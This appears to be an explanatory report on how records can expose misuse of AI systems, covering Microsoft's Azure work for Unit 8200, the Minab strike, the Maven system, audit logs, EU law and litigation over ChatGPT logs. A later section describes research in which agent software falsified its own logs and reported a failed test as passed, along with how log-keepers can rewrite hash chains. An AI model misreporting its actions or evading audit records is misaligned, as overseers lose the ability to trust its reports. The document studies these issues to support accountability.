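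Anyone could request the records in the Flock case, but the Israeli army's Unit 8200, a signals intelligence unit comparable to the American NSA, does not answer such requests from the people it watches. On 6 August 2025, the *Guardian* and two outlets covering Israel and the Palestinian territories, +972 Magazine and Local Call, published a joint investigation of the unit. According to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, the unit had moved recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls onto Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing platform.

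The reporters had internal Microsoft documents leaked to the *Guardian* and interviews with 11 people from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence. The documents gave the strongest evidence about the business relationship. In late 2021, the unit's commander, Yossi Sariel, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. Engineers from both sides then worked on a separate area of Azure for the unit, and one document described their contact as "daily, top down and bottom up". Microsoft expected hundreds of millions of dollars from the partnership over five years.

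The leaked documents also suggested that by July 2025 Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data. The reporters converted this storage total into roughly 200 million hours of audio. The conversion implies a recording quality of about 128 kilobits per second, twice the rate of a standard digital phone line, so the same space could hold far more calls. However, some of the data may not have been calls. Dozens of Israeli army units buy cloud services from Microsoft, and the reporters acknowledged they could not tell how much of the total belonged to Unit 8200.

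The reporters relied on human sources to learn what the recordings were and how the army used them. These sources said that the unit could previously store the calls of tens of thousands of suspects, and that Azure let it store those of millions. The ambition was "a million calls an hour". Three intelligence sources said that the unit had used the collection to plan lethal airstrikes in Gaza. One officer said that the army looked there for an excuse when it wanted to arrest somebody without a good enough reason. Several others insisted that the collection had saved Israeli lives by revealing planned attacks.

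The investigation mainly established that the army was collecting calls on a very large scale, and cloud storage played a larger part in this than AI did. The unit did have a system that rated Palestinians' text messages by how dangerous they seemed, and the Israeli defence ministry bought AI services from Microsoft, including translation. The collected calls become more useful as AI gets better at transcribing and searching speech, because no staff could listen to them all.

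Microsoft had already reviewed its dealings with the Israeli military. In a statement that May, Microsoft (2025) reported that it had interviewed dozens of employees, assessed documents and found no evidence that the ministry had broken its terms of service. It also admitted that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers. After the August article, it hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review.

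Fifty days after publication, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had disabled some of the cloud storage and AI services used by a unit of the defence ministry. Smith (2025) explained in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that Microsoft had not opened any of the ministry's files, because it promises customers not to do so in this kind of investigation. The reviewers instead went through Microsoft's own business records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, and found information about the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and its use of AI services.

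Those records supported parts of the reporting, but they could hardly show whose voices were on the recordings, so Microsoft depended on the journalists for that. Smith thanked the *Guardian* and acknowledged that some of its sources were outside Microsoft and had information the company could not get without breaking its promise to customers.

The first review most likely missed all this because nobody had told the reviewers where to look. Microsoft described the August allegations as "additional and precise", and reviewers could learn little from a large amount of storage in a Dutch data centre until someone explained what was in it. People inside the company may also have known more than they reported. The Decoder, citing the Israeli newspaper *Globes*, wrote in 2026 that Microsoft had investigated whether its Israeli subsidiary was open enough with headquarters about the ministry's use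 of its systems.

Microsoft restricted services to Israel after a leak. It could act quickly because its terms of service prohibit mass surveillance of civilians and it did not need a court's permission to enforce them. In 2022, a legal opinion from Israel's Justice Ministry had instead warned that French and German laws on companies' supply chains might lead to orders restricting such services.

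The unit probably lost a supplier but kept its recordings. An Israeli security official told the Associated Press that the decision would do "no damage to the operational capabilities" of the army, as SecurityWeek reported. Microsoft would not explain how it would prevent the work from moving to any of the hundreds of other Azure subscriptions the army controlled. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* cites public reports that the ministry planned to transfer the data to a competing cloud.

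In August 2025, Microsoft promised to share the review's factual findings with the public. The summary it released in June 2026 largely repeated what Smith had told staff nine months earlier. It also listed five steps, including stricter checks before national security contracts and an anonymous channel for employees to raise concerns. Shareholders had rejected a proposal for a wider assessment of the company's human rights checks in December 2025, according to The National (2026). EFF and four other groups asked for the full findings in May 2026, shortly before reports that Microsoft had fired the head of its Israeli business. More than a dozen employees who protested against the contracts had been fired or arrested by the time Microsoft disabled the services.

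### Rotterdam, Meta's chatbot rules and two Chinese firms

Reporters have occasionally obtained an AI model itself. Rotterdam used one for several years to decide which welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. After many freedom of information requests, the newsroom Lighthouse Reports obtained the model and the data the city had trained it on, and published its findings with the magazine *WIRED* in March 2023.

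Because the reporters had the model itself and not just a user guide, they could enter an imaginary person, change one detail, and see how the risk score moved. Being a woman, having children or speaking poor Dutch all tended to raise it. This evidence was very strong because it did not depend on anyone's account of how the system worked. Rotterdam had already suspended the model in 2021, so the findings came too late to stop its use, but the reporters could tell the people it had scored why the city might have picked them.

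In August 2025, Reuters revealed that a leaked Meta policy document for staff allowed the company's chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passage after Reuters asked about it, and a US senator opened an inquiry. Outsiders could not have inferred from a few strange chats that Meta was prepared to permit such conversations, and the company could have dismissed those chats as malfunctions. However, the document did not show what a chatbot had told any particular child, or how often.

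The same summer, researchers at Vanderbilt University obtained internal documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company. *The New York Times* reported that GoLaxy had built a system that used AI to profile people and write messages meant to influence them, and that it had collected information on members of the US Congress. The company denied it. In September, a group of news outlets and human rights organisations published findings from a much larger leak at Geedge Networks, another Chinese firm. Geedge had sold tools for monitoring and blocking internet traffic to several governments, including those of Myanmar and Pakistan.

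The two leaks alerted foreign governments and researchers but had little visible effect in China, where the authorities buy this kind of technology.

### What reporters have rarely seen

Most of these exposures came from documents about an AI system or from logs of who had used it. The documents include the Xinjiang bulletins, the Palantir user guide, Meta's rules and the GoLaxy files, and the logs include Flock's records of people's searches. Hardly any exposure has come from a record of what a model was asked and what it answered. Even in Rotterdam, the reporters had to produce most of the answers themselves by running the model again.

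Outsiders have learned a fair amount about what AI systems are for and who uses them, but much less about what a system did in a particular case, which is sometimes the only question that matters. This is probably because more people hold the first kind of record. A policy has to reach the employees who apply it, and a user guide has to reach the users. In Flock's case, thousands of police departments can call up entries about the same search. But a record of a model's inputs and outputs may sit in a single system that few people can open, if anyone keeps it at all.

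### Minab: the records are still missing

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern town of Minab. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died. A UN mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

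The US military chose targets in its war on Iran with the help of the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence from many sources. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reported that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon used it to identify the most important targets and help pick weapons. Anthropic's model Claude was part of Maven, according to The Decoder. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reported that the military struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. That is more than one every minute and a half, although many people worked on them at once and planners had presumably prepared some in advance. Former officials told O'Connor that the software had largely performed as programmed, and that the people behind it may have been unable to keep up.

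Since then, reporters have offered several explanations, all from people describing records that the public has not seen. In March, sources told Semafor that people, not AI, were to blame. According to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, the school stood on a former military site, and a human reviewer with old information would have had little reason to doubt the target. According to The Decoder's summary of its report, the *Los Angeles Times* found that an analyst had flagged changes at the site in 2019, but the note went unseen because the military's systems did not exchange data.

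Three of CNN's sources said that, for the sake of "expediency", the military had ignored repeated warnings to recheck the old intelligence, even though the alerts were inside its own target-development platform. The New Arab reported their claims in *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*.

In September, Bloomberg published the most detailed account of the strike on an Iranian school, citing officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review. It reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. It listed outdated intelligence, old satellite images, staffing cuts and over-reliance on AI as contributing causes. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises the account, but its headline is misleading because the Pentagon had published no findings and AI was only one of the four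 causes.

Whether Minab was an abuse of power depends on which of these accounts is true. If an analyst's note was stuck in a system that nobody opened, the strike was a terrible failure of organisation. If officers saw a warning and dismissed it to keep up the pace, they may have broken their duty under the laws of war to do everything feasible to check that a target is military. Reliance on AI could fit either account, since a tired reviewer might trust a recommendation without realising it, and a commander might decide that checking recommendations took too long.

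The companies involved have not settled the question. Palantir maintains there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, but he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (June 2026). In October, retired general David Petraeus also said he believed a human had made the final decision. Even if he is right, his account does not establish what the software showed that person.

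The Pentagon probably knows a good deal more. A US official told the Associated Press that the military had evidence almost at once that the school had been hit (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Investigators sent their findings in April to Central Command, the headquarters responsible for the Middle East. An official blamed the subsequent delay on the need to examine failures that went back years, according to a CNN report carried by the television station KEYT. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026), but the Pentagon had still not released them by 26 November, almost nine months after the strike.

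A single Flock search left records at thousands of police departments, and one department's records were enough to expose it. The Pentagon and perhaps its contractors hold whatever Maven recorded about the school. Nobody outside has been able to establish which target details, warnings and approvals Maven kept.

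## Which records would prove that an AI system was misused?

An investigator with full access to a system like Maven would still need to know which records to look for. An AI system can leave at least eight kinds, written by different people and programs, often in different organisations. One kind alone will rarely prove misuse.

It helps investigators to make the accusation specific before they look at records. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, argues that nobody can check a statement such as "our agent is safe" until it names a policy, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it, and who writes them. The same goes for accusations. "The tax agency uses AI against the opposition" is too vague to prove, but an investigator can test the claim that "in March, an official used the agency's AI system to pick people for audit because of their politics."

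Suppose an adviser to a finance minister emails a division head at the tax agency a list of 400 people, 300 of whom have given money to the opposition. The division head uploads the list to the agency's AI agent, a model that can operate other software by itself, and asks it to rank the people by how much money an audit would probably recover. The agent opens 400 tax returns and produces a ranking, and auditors open cases on the top 60.

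### What each record proves

The log of prompts and outputs records what the official typed, the uploaded file and the answer, so it is the best evidence of what somebody asked for. If a careless official typed "rank these opposition donors", the log would be nearly enough to prove misuse. The division head typed something harmless, so the evidence is in the list. If two per cent of taxpayers give to the opposition, 400 names chosen without regard to politics would include about eight donors. Donors tend to be richer than other people, so a list of wealthy taxpayers might include forty, but it is very unlikely to include 300. The log can't show who was at the keyboard or whether anyone acted on the answer.

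The system prompt shows what the agency told the model to do for every user. A line telling the model to treat political donations as a sign of tax risk would shift suspicion from the official who typed the request to whoever wrote the line. Investigators need the version in force on the day, because an operator can change the text in seconds, as somebody at xAI did. Models don't always follow their instructions, so finding the line does not prove that it affected the ranking.

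An agent may also leave a list of its tool actions, showing which files it opened, what it searched for and where it sent the result. In the example, the list shows that the agent opened 400 tax returns within a few minutes. The agent's own software usually writes this list, which is a weakness. But the tax database keeps its own access log, and if that log shows the same returns at the same times, an investigator no longer has to trust the agent's software.

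Access and permission logs tie an action to an account and a time, and may show who approved it, but they do not show what the approver understood. Zhao works through an invented case in which a firm promises that a person approves every external email its agent sends. For one email, the agent's chat window recorded that a user had confirmed it, but the server that issues permissions, which a different team runs, held no approval, so the promise was false. For another email, the firm had lost the server's log for the relevant hour while moving its storage. Zhao calls that email "undecidable" because the lost log may have contained an approval.

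Investigators also need to know which version of the model was running. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) write in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* that after a harm, organisations often cannot reconstruct which version was live or who approved its release. The details are scattered across engineering tools, configuration files and email threads. With the exact version and system prompt, an investigator could repeat the request, keeping the incomes the same and changing the politics, much as reporters did with Rotterdam's welfare model. This would show how the model tends to rank people, but it would not prove what the model answered in March, because many models answer the same question differently each time.

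An official could avoid leaving an incriminating prompt by biasing the model beforehand through fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. If the examples were past audits of political opponents, the model could learn to select similar people for audit, and every later request would look innocent. The dataset proves what engineers trained the model on, but it is hard to trace one answer to particular examples, and a skewed dataset may come from old habits rather than a plan. Investigators therefore also need to know who chose and approved the data. Ojewale and colleagues want organisations to store such approvals, and any waivers, with the technical records.

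Safety-test results show what an organisation knew and when. If a January test found that the model ranked donors unusually high, and managers switched the model on in February, they can't claim that the high rankings surprised them. A good result proves less, because a model may do well on a test and badly on real cases. Zhao reports that a set of rules for spotting AI agents with excessive permissions scored 0.65 out of 1 overall, but between 0.41 and 0.96 depending on where the test cases came from.

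Internal policies and messages are usually the only records that reveal a purpose. The adviser's email shows that the names came from the minister's office, but not whether the division head obeyed. A written policy against political selection also helps, because it makes a questionable ranking a breach of the rules.

### Who ordered the audits?

The case against the minister's office needs several of these records together.

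| Question | Record | What writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the names? | The adviser's email with the list attached | Email servers at the ministry and the agency |
| Did the model receive the same list? | The hash of the uploaded file, compared with the hash of the attachment | The AI system and the email servers |
| Which official made the request? | The sign-in log and the record of who entered the building | The agency's login and door systems |
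| What did the agent do? | Its tool actions and the tax database's access log | The agent's software and the database |
| Did anyone act on the ranking? | The 60 audit files, with the name of whoever approved each | The audit department's case system |

The matching hashes tie the order to the act. The email alone proves a request, and the prompt log alone proves a ranking. If the two files have the same fingerprint, the model ranked the very list that the minister's office sent. (If the division head had opened the file and saved it again, the hash would probably change, and the investigator would have to compare the names instead.)

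Without the email, the evidence implicates no one above the division head, who can claim that the list came from routine screening. The audit files are needed to show that anyone acted on the ranking. The prompt log may well be missing, but the email, the database log and the audit files would still make a strong case. If the minister gave the order by phone, the records implicate no one above the adviser, and a reporter needs somebody who heard the call.

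Zhao proves that one authentic exception can refute a claim about everything an AI system did, provided the log that should hold the permission is complete. Confirming the claim requires evidence about every action. A single ranking of political opponents therefore disproves an agency's statement that it never uses AI for political ends, while the agency could hardly prove that the statement is true.

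### Records that nobody makes or keeps

Companies that provide models often delete prompts quickly or never store them. According to its developer documentation, OpenAI by default keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may include prompts and answers, for up to 30 days when customers connect their own software to its models. It can keep them longer if the law requires it or to prevent harm.

Approved customers can use an arrangement called zero data retention, under which OpenAI doesn't keep prompts or answers after it has processed a request, as OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains. Any remaining copy is on the customer's computers. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reported that if OpenAI's automated checks detect misuse, its staff learn the type and severity of the problem but cannot open the content,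 and customers investigate through their own systems. If the customer were the tax agency, the agency suspected of misuse would hold the only copy and investigate itself. Microsoft's reviewers faced a similar limit when they had to rely on Microsoft's own business records to study Unit 8200.

Anthropic, by contrast, required business customers to accept 30 days of data retention to use its strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). It then announced a programme that would let businesses with zero-retention policies keep the data on their own servers or with certain cloud providers. Even 30 days is short for the 60 people in the example, who might not hear about their audits until months later.

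An investigator may also ask the wrong company for records. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, when a customer uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, the data is processed by Amazon, not Anthropic.

Models on classified networks are even harder to investigate. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to use their AI on such networks (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). These networks may well log more than ordinary ones, but the logs are secret too. The Senate bill would require large AI contractors to tell the Pentagon who has access to their models, and to report thefts and worrying model behaviour. These reports might reveal a great deal about the contractors, but they would go to the Pentagon, whose own use of the models is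 harder to check.

Using an open-weight model, which anyone can download, may leave no record with any company, because an agency could run the model on its own computers. Whoever controls those computers decides whether to keep a log and can wipe the disks afterwards. But the model would still need the tax returns, so an investigator would start with the tax database and the audit files.

### What EU law requires

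The European Union's AI Act will make some of these records compulsory. Its logging rules apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many uses of AI in policing, border control, hiring and public benefits. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Under Article 19, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 6 — 49)*, the system's provider must keep the logs for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets the same minimum for organisations that use the system. Each must keep only the logs it controls, and other laws, especially on data protection, can set a different period.

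The EU AI Act gives a detailed list of what to log only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match, and who checked the result. For other high-risk systems, Article 12 requires in general terms that logs record events that help to identify risks and monitor the system. Zhao objects that the article does not name the records that would settle a given claim or say who should write them.

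These duties were due to start in August 2026. An EU amending law of 8 July 2026, published on EUR-Lex, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that count as high-risk because of how people use them, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already in use by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

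The tax agency in the example might never have to comply. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, one of the Act's recitals, which explain how to read it, excludes AI used in tax authorities' administrative proceedings from the high-risk law-enforcement category. The Act also doesn't apply to purely military or national security uses. The July amendments let the EU's AI Office order some companies to preserve data, mainly those that build both a model and the system on top of it, but this helps only if someone already suspects a problem.

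Six months is also short for abuse that victims discover late. A reporter who asks in December about a list from March may find that the agency has lawfully deleted the log. The Danville log, which revealed the immigration searches, covered about eleven months.

### How a tamper-evident log works

A log is of little use if its keeper can secretly edit it. A *tamper-evident log* lets others detect whether an entry was later deleted or altered. *NovaFabric* (2026), which proposes such a log for AI agents, traces the method to Haber and Stornetta's scheme for time-stamping documents.

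The simplest version is a hash chain. Each entry gets a hash, which the program computes from the entry and the previous hash:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), entry i)

Here H is the hash function, h(i) is the hash of entry number i, and h(0) is a fixed starting value. Suppose the agency's log has three entries, in which the official signs in, uploads the list and downloads the ranking. The program computes h(1) from h(0) and the sign-in, h(2) from h(1) and the upload, and h(3) from h(2) and the download. If the official later edits the upload entry to disguise the list, anyone who recalculates h(2) will get a different value from the one in the log. If the official deletes the upload entry, h(3) will no longer match the remaining entries, because the program used h(2) to compute it.

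However, somebody who controls the server could edit the upload and then recalculate h(2) and h(3). The formula needs no secret key, and an ordinary laptop could redo a million entries in seconds. The new chain would be consistent, and only an outsider who already held the old h(3) could show that it was false. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a hash-chained log for AI agents, acknowledges this limit and lets operators copy the latest hash to outside storage. Another server belonging to the same agency would not be enough because, as *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out, a log inside the operator's own domain still requires everyone to trust the operator.

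The outsider could be a court, a newspaper or a public time-stamping service. A hash is typically 32 bytes long, and nobody can work back from it to the entries, so the outsider learns no secrets. The agency has to send hashes often, because if it sends one only at midnight, staff have until then to rewrite that day's entries. A lodged hash also reveals when someone has deleted entries from the end of the log, which would otherwise leave a shorter chain that still looks valid.

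Checking one entry in a chain is awkward because the outsider has to recalculate every later hash, which takes data from all the later entries. A hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, avoids this. The program hashes every entry, combines the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats the pairing and hashing until one hash remains, called the root. Each round halves the number of hashes, so a log of 1,048,576 (2^20) entries reaches its root after 20 rounds.

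To prove that the upload is in the log, the agency hands over the upload and one neighbouring hash from each round. The outsider hashes the upload, combines that hash with its neighbour and hashes the pair, then repeats this step with each remaining neighbour. If the final hash matches the root the outsider already holds, the upload is in the log. The proof takes 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes, and the outsider sees none of the other entries. Doubling the log adds only one hash to the proof.

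According to *Right to History* (2026), hash trees already protect billions of certificates, the files that websites use to prove their identity, through a system of public logs called Certificate Transparency.

But neither a chain nor a tree can reveal an action that nobody logged. If the official switches off logging before uploading the list, all the hashes will still match. Zhao proves this by comparing two possible histories. In one, an agent takes two permitted actions and logs both. In the other, it also takes a forbidden action and leaves it out of the log. The two logs are identical, even if digitally signed, so anyone who reads only the log must reach the same verdict on both histories, and "no violation" would be wrong for the second. The investigator needs a record that the suspect does not write, such as the tax database's access log.

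### Does anyone use such logs for AI agents?

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the weakness on AI agents that write computer code. They added a hash chain to one agent's software and made the software falsify its own log. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never produced. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

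The researchers then added a separate program that recorded every message to and from the model, every process the agent started and every file it changed. They compared this record with the agent's log to find entries that were missing and entries that had been made up. On runs with a model from a third company, with the rules fixed in advance, the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarm on 84 unaltered logs. It also found a fault that nobody had planted, in which SWE-agent, a widely used program, had silently left out tool calls that the model had made in 19 of 28 runs.

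A false log can also introduce errors into an accurate one. In another experiment, the agent's software reported to the model that a failed test had passed. In all 11 cases, the record of messages then contained the same false result, and only the record of processes exposed it. This is one more reason to start the tax investigation with the database.

As another check, the team retrieved the model provider's copies of all 708 calls from the runs with the third company's model, and every one matched. Such copies are valuable to an investigator because the agency can't alter them, but under a zero-retention contract the provider keeps none. The experiment was small, with tasks of at most seven minutes. Apart from the check against the provider's copies, its results also depended on the honesty of whoever ran the separate program, so an agency suspected of abuse should not run that program.

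Hardly anyone seems to use logs that outsiders can check. Dai and colleagues examined 16 software frameworks for running agents and found that none kept a record that an outsider could verify without trusting the software that wrote it. They used an AI model to assess the source code, and a model from another company also found none. They also report that Dapr, a toolkit for automated workflows, offers tamper detection but leaves it off by default.

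There are many proposals for tamper-evident records. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) combines hash chains, hash trees and outside copies of the hashes, but explicitly does not aim to guarantee that every event is recorded. Zhao reports that a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, would require tamper-evident audit records for agents. The draft is a work in progress and creates no legal duty.

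### When the log itself becomes surveillance

People tell AI systems about their illnesses, debts and politics. A permanent record of those conversations would make it much easier for an official to find opponents. Even a log limited to one agency can harm people who did nothing wrong. If an employee asked the agency's AI system to help draft a complaint about the 400 names, a complete log would let the accused managers read the draft. The unredacted Flock logs have already exposed people in a similar way.

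This objection is much stronger against logging the public than against logging officials, because an official who opens 400 tax returns has power over other people and a citizen who asks a chatbot about a rash does not. Zhao also recommends that an independent log keep only the details needed for the check. For example, the tax database could record the account, the time and the taxpayer's number without copying the return.

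Another safeguard is to encrypt the log. *Agent Flight Recorder* encrypts the contents of entries by default and lets users disclose one event without the rest. Outsiders can check that the log is intact without reading it. OpenAI is developing a related option that stores a customer's content under keys only the customer controls. Such keys protect a hospital's patients, but a tax agency with the only key to its own log could refuse to open it or falsely claim to have lost the key.

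Several parties can hold the key together. A method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979 splits a key among five people so that any three of them can rebuild it. A program picks a random parabola that crosses the vertical axis at a height equal to the key, and gives each person a different point on the curve. Three points determine the parabola and therefore the key. Two people learn nothing about the key, because for every possible key there is a parabola that passes through both their points. The five could be a court, a data protection authority, an ombudsman, a parliamentary committee and the agency itself. The agency could neither read the log alone nor stop the others from opening it. But this fails if the government controls three of the five, which is a real danger in a country where tax audits target the opposition.

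Keeping records for a limited time reduces what anyone can steal or misuse. Deleting an entry normally breaks a hash chain, so *aiAuthZ* builds its chain from a hash of each entry's contents instead of the contents themselves. When the retention period ends, the program wipes the contents and keeps the hash. The chain can still be verified, and the record still shows that each decision was made and what the outcome was. A leaker who had kept a copy of a deleted prompt could even show that it matched the hash. But anyone with the hash could also work out which name a short entry contained by hashing every name on the electoral roll. Mixing a random number into each entry before hashing prevents this, though the leaker then needs a copy of that number too.

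Sealing also makes leaks harder. One insider can copy an ordinary log, but a whistleblower can't read a log that takes three institutions to open. Sealed logs therefore work best where courts and regulators are willing to open them. Elsewhere, a source would have to rely on readable records from ordinary systems, such as the tax database's access log and the audit files.

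## Who can obtain those records by lawful means?

A reporter could file a public records request with the tax agency, and one of the 60 people under audit could sue and demand the prompt log in discovery. A parliamentary committee or a regulator could order the agency to hand over the log, and the agency might invite independent experts to examine it. Someone planning an abuse could learn the limits of each route in advance.

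### Asking for the prompts

Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology refused a January 2025 request for the complete ChatGPT history of its minister, Peter Kyle, who had said publicly that he used the chatbot in his job (*FOI2025-00038*, 2025). In March, however, *New Scientist* published records of Kyle's use that it had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. The magazine described its request as "believed to be a world-first test" (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Tips on prompting ChatGPT for UK technology secretary Peter Kyle*). The two requests probably differed in scope, since a complete history mixes private questions with official ones and the Act covers only official information.

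Kyle had asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on, according to UKTN's *Tech secretary turns to ChatGPT for advice on AI, podcasts and quantum* (2025). Those prompts suggest no abuse, but the department had accepted that a minister's prompts can be official information. Its decision does not bind anyone else. The New World's *Will this stop politicians from using AI?* explains that earlier requests for ministers' search histories had failed because a search does not produce new information. A chatbot does, because it writes a new answer each time. That distinction will be hard to maintain now that search engines write answers too.

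Thousands of British officials also used the civil service's own chatbot, Redbox. Departments told *New Scientist* they kept no record of the prompts, according to Mishcon de Reya's *UK Government use of AI* (2025). So the minister's ChatGPT account left a better public record than the government's own system.

Cascade PBS and the radio station KNKX asked nearly a dozen cities in Washington State for two years of employees' ChatGPT logs. Bellingham and Everett answered fastest and most fully, while Seattle released its logs in instalments, according to OPB's *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work* (2025). Most of the logs showed staff doing mundane tasks such as debugging code or summarising meeting notes, but one Bellingham employee had asked ChatGPT to help ensure that a preferred vendor won a large city contract. The city opened an independent investigation, according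 to KNKX's *Bellingham staffer asked ChatGPT to ‘exclude’ vendor from city contract* (2026).

This is a rare case in which outsiders have read what an official typed to a model. The prompt is strong evidence of what the employee wanted, but investigators would need the bids and scoring sheets to learn whether it changed the result. Sanford (2025) reported in *As Washington state government officials embrace AI, policies are still catching up* that local governments were still working out their AI policies at the time. The employee probably didn't expect a reporter to read the chat. Officials who have heard of the case may be more careful about what they type, like the police officers who learned to enter vague reasons into Flock.

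The US Federal Records Act defines a record by its content and purpose, whatever machine holds it, so a prompt that an official types in the course of public business can count as a record just as a memo can. But the agency initially decides whether the prompt is worth keeping. A general schedule lets agencies destroy "intermediary" records, meaning working material, once they no longer need them, and an official could easily put prompts in that category.

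White House records are harder to obtain. The Freedom of Information Act does not cover the president's closest advisers, and the Presidential Records Act, as Congress wrote it in 1978, does not let the public request records until five years after a president leaves office. Under that timetable, the public could not request a prompt that a presidential adviser typed in 2026 until January 2034.

### Trade secrets, contractors and spies

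An American agency that has kept a record can still withhold confidential commercial information that a company gave it. Until 2019 many courts required proof that disclosure would do the company substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court then dropped that test, and the main question now is whether the company normally keeps the information private, as AI companies normally do with system prompts, training data and test results.

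A contractor's own files are a separate problem because a company is not a public body. Danville could release its Flock log because its police department could retrieve it. If only Palantir held the log of a tool that ICE used, a requester would first have to show that Palantir was keeping it on ICE's behalf.

Security agencies have the widest protection from disclosure. Britain's Freedom of Information Act does not apply to MI5, MI6 or the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. Other departments can withhold anything that came from those agencies or relates to them, without weighing the public interest. American security agencies are subject to the US Freedom of Information Act, but they can refuse even to confirm that a record exists.

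Privacy International therefore had to piece together its account of intelligence agencies' AI from leaked documents, procurement notices and public statements. It established that Britain had allocated a further £330 million over four years to a fund for security technology, and that the heads of the CIA and MI6 had boasted in 2024 about their use of AI. Such sources show what agencies buy and what they want to be known for, but not how a model picked out a particular person.

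### Suing for the logs

A court can order a private company to produce records that no freedom of information law covers. The biggest example involving AI is the copyright suit that *The New York Times* filed against OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023 over the use of its articles to build ChatGPT. Other newspapers joined, and they wanted ChatGPT's logs to see how often it reproduced their work.

OpenAI normally erases chats that users delete, so the newspapers asked the court to stop the deletions. Within days Ona Wang, the magistrate judge who handles disputes over evidence in the case, ordered OpenAI to keep all ChatGPT logs indefinitely, including deleted and temporary chats. OpenAI objected that the order made it abandon "long-standing privacy norms". Sidney Stein, the district judge above Wang, rejected the objection because OpenAI's user agreement allowed it to keep data for a legal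 process, according to *NYT to start searching deleted ChatGPT logs after beating OpenAI in court*. The duty to keep new chats ended in September 2025, but the older ones were still in dispute.

In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI had offered to search for conversations involving the newspapers and produce only those. Wang found that the whole sample could help test the alleged copying, the damages and OpenAI's defence of fair use, according to Analytics Insight's *Judge Orders OpenAI to Hand Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs*. Even a chat about cooking is relevant to fair use, because that defence depends partly on what people ordinarily do with ChatGPT. Wang also noted that OpenAI stores "tens of billions" of logs, so the sample was at most about 0.1% of them.

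OpenAI mainly objected that the order invaded the privacy of its users, who had no part in the lawsuit. Wang answered that OpenAI had removed identifying details from all 20 million chats and that existing court orders restricted who could see them, as Law360 reported. Stein upheld the order in January 2026, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*.

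The privacy objection deserved more weight than it got. Chat logs that mention someone's illness, job and small town can identify them without a name, and nobody asked the users. But OpenAI's alternative would have let the company decide which of its own records were relevant, and the newspapers now allege that it misled them about that. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reported that in July 2026 they accused OpenAI of deleting conversation logs and of concealing for two years that it had tools to search its outputs for their articles. They asked the judge to penalise the company, which did not immediately comment. These are the newspapers' claims. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported that in March Wang had put off an earlier request for sanctions, while ordering OpenAI to produce 88 million more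 logs and parts of its president's journal.

The case shows that a court can make an AI company save and hand over millions of conversations. It would help much less against the tax agency. The 20 million chats left out business and education accounts and customers who connect their own software to the models, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). Those are the services a public body would be likely to use. The lawyers who read the logs cannot publish them. Litigation is also expensive. The *Times* had already spent more than $28 million fighting AI companies in court, according to O'Brien and Noveck's *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026).

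A plaintiff must also know enough to sue. The ACLU, for example, could challenge the NSA's phone records programme only after Snowden's leak. A government defendant can ask the court to exclude evidence on the ground that disclosing it would endanger national security.

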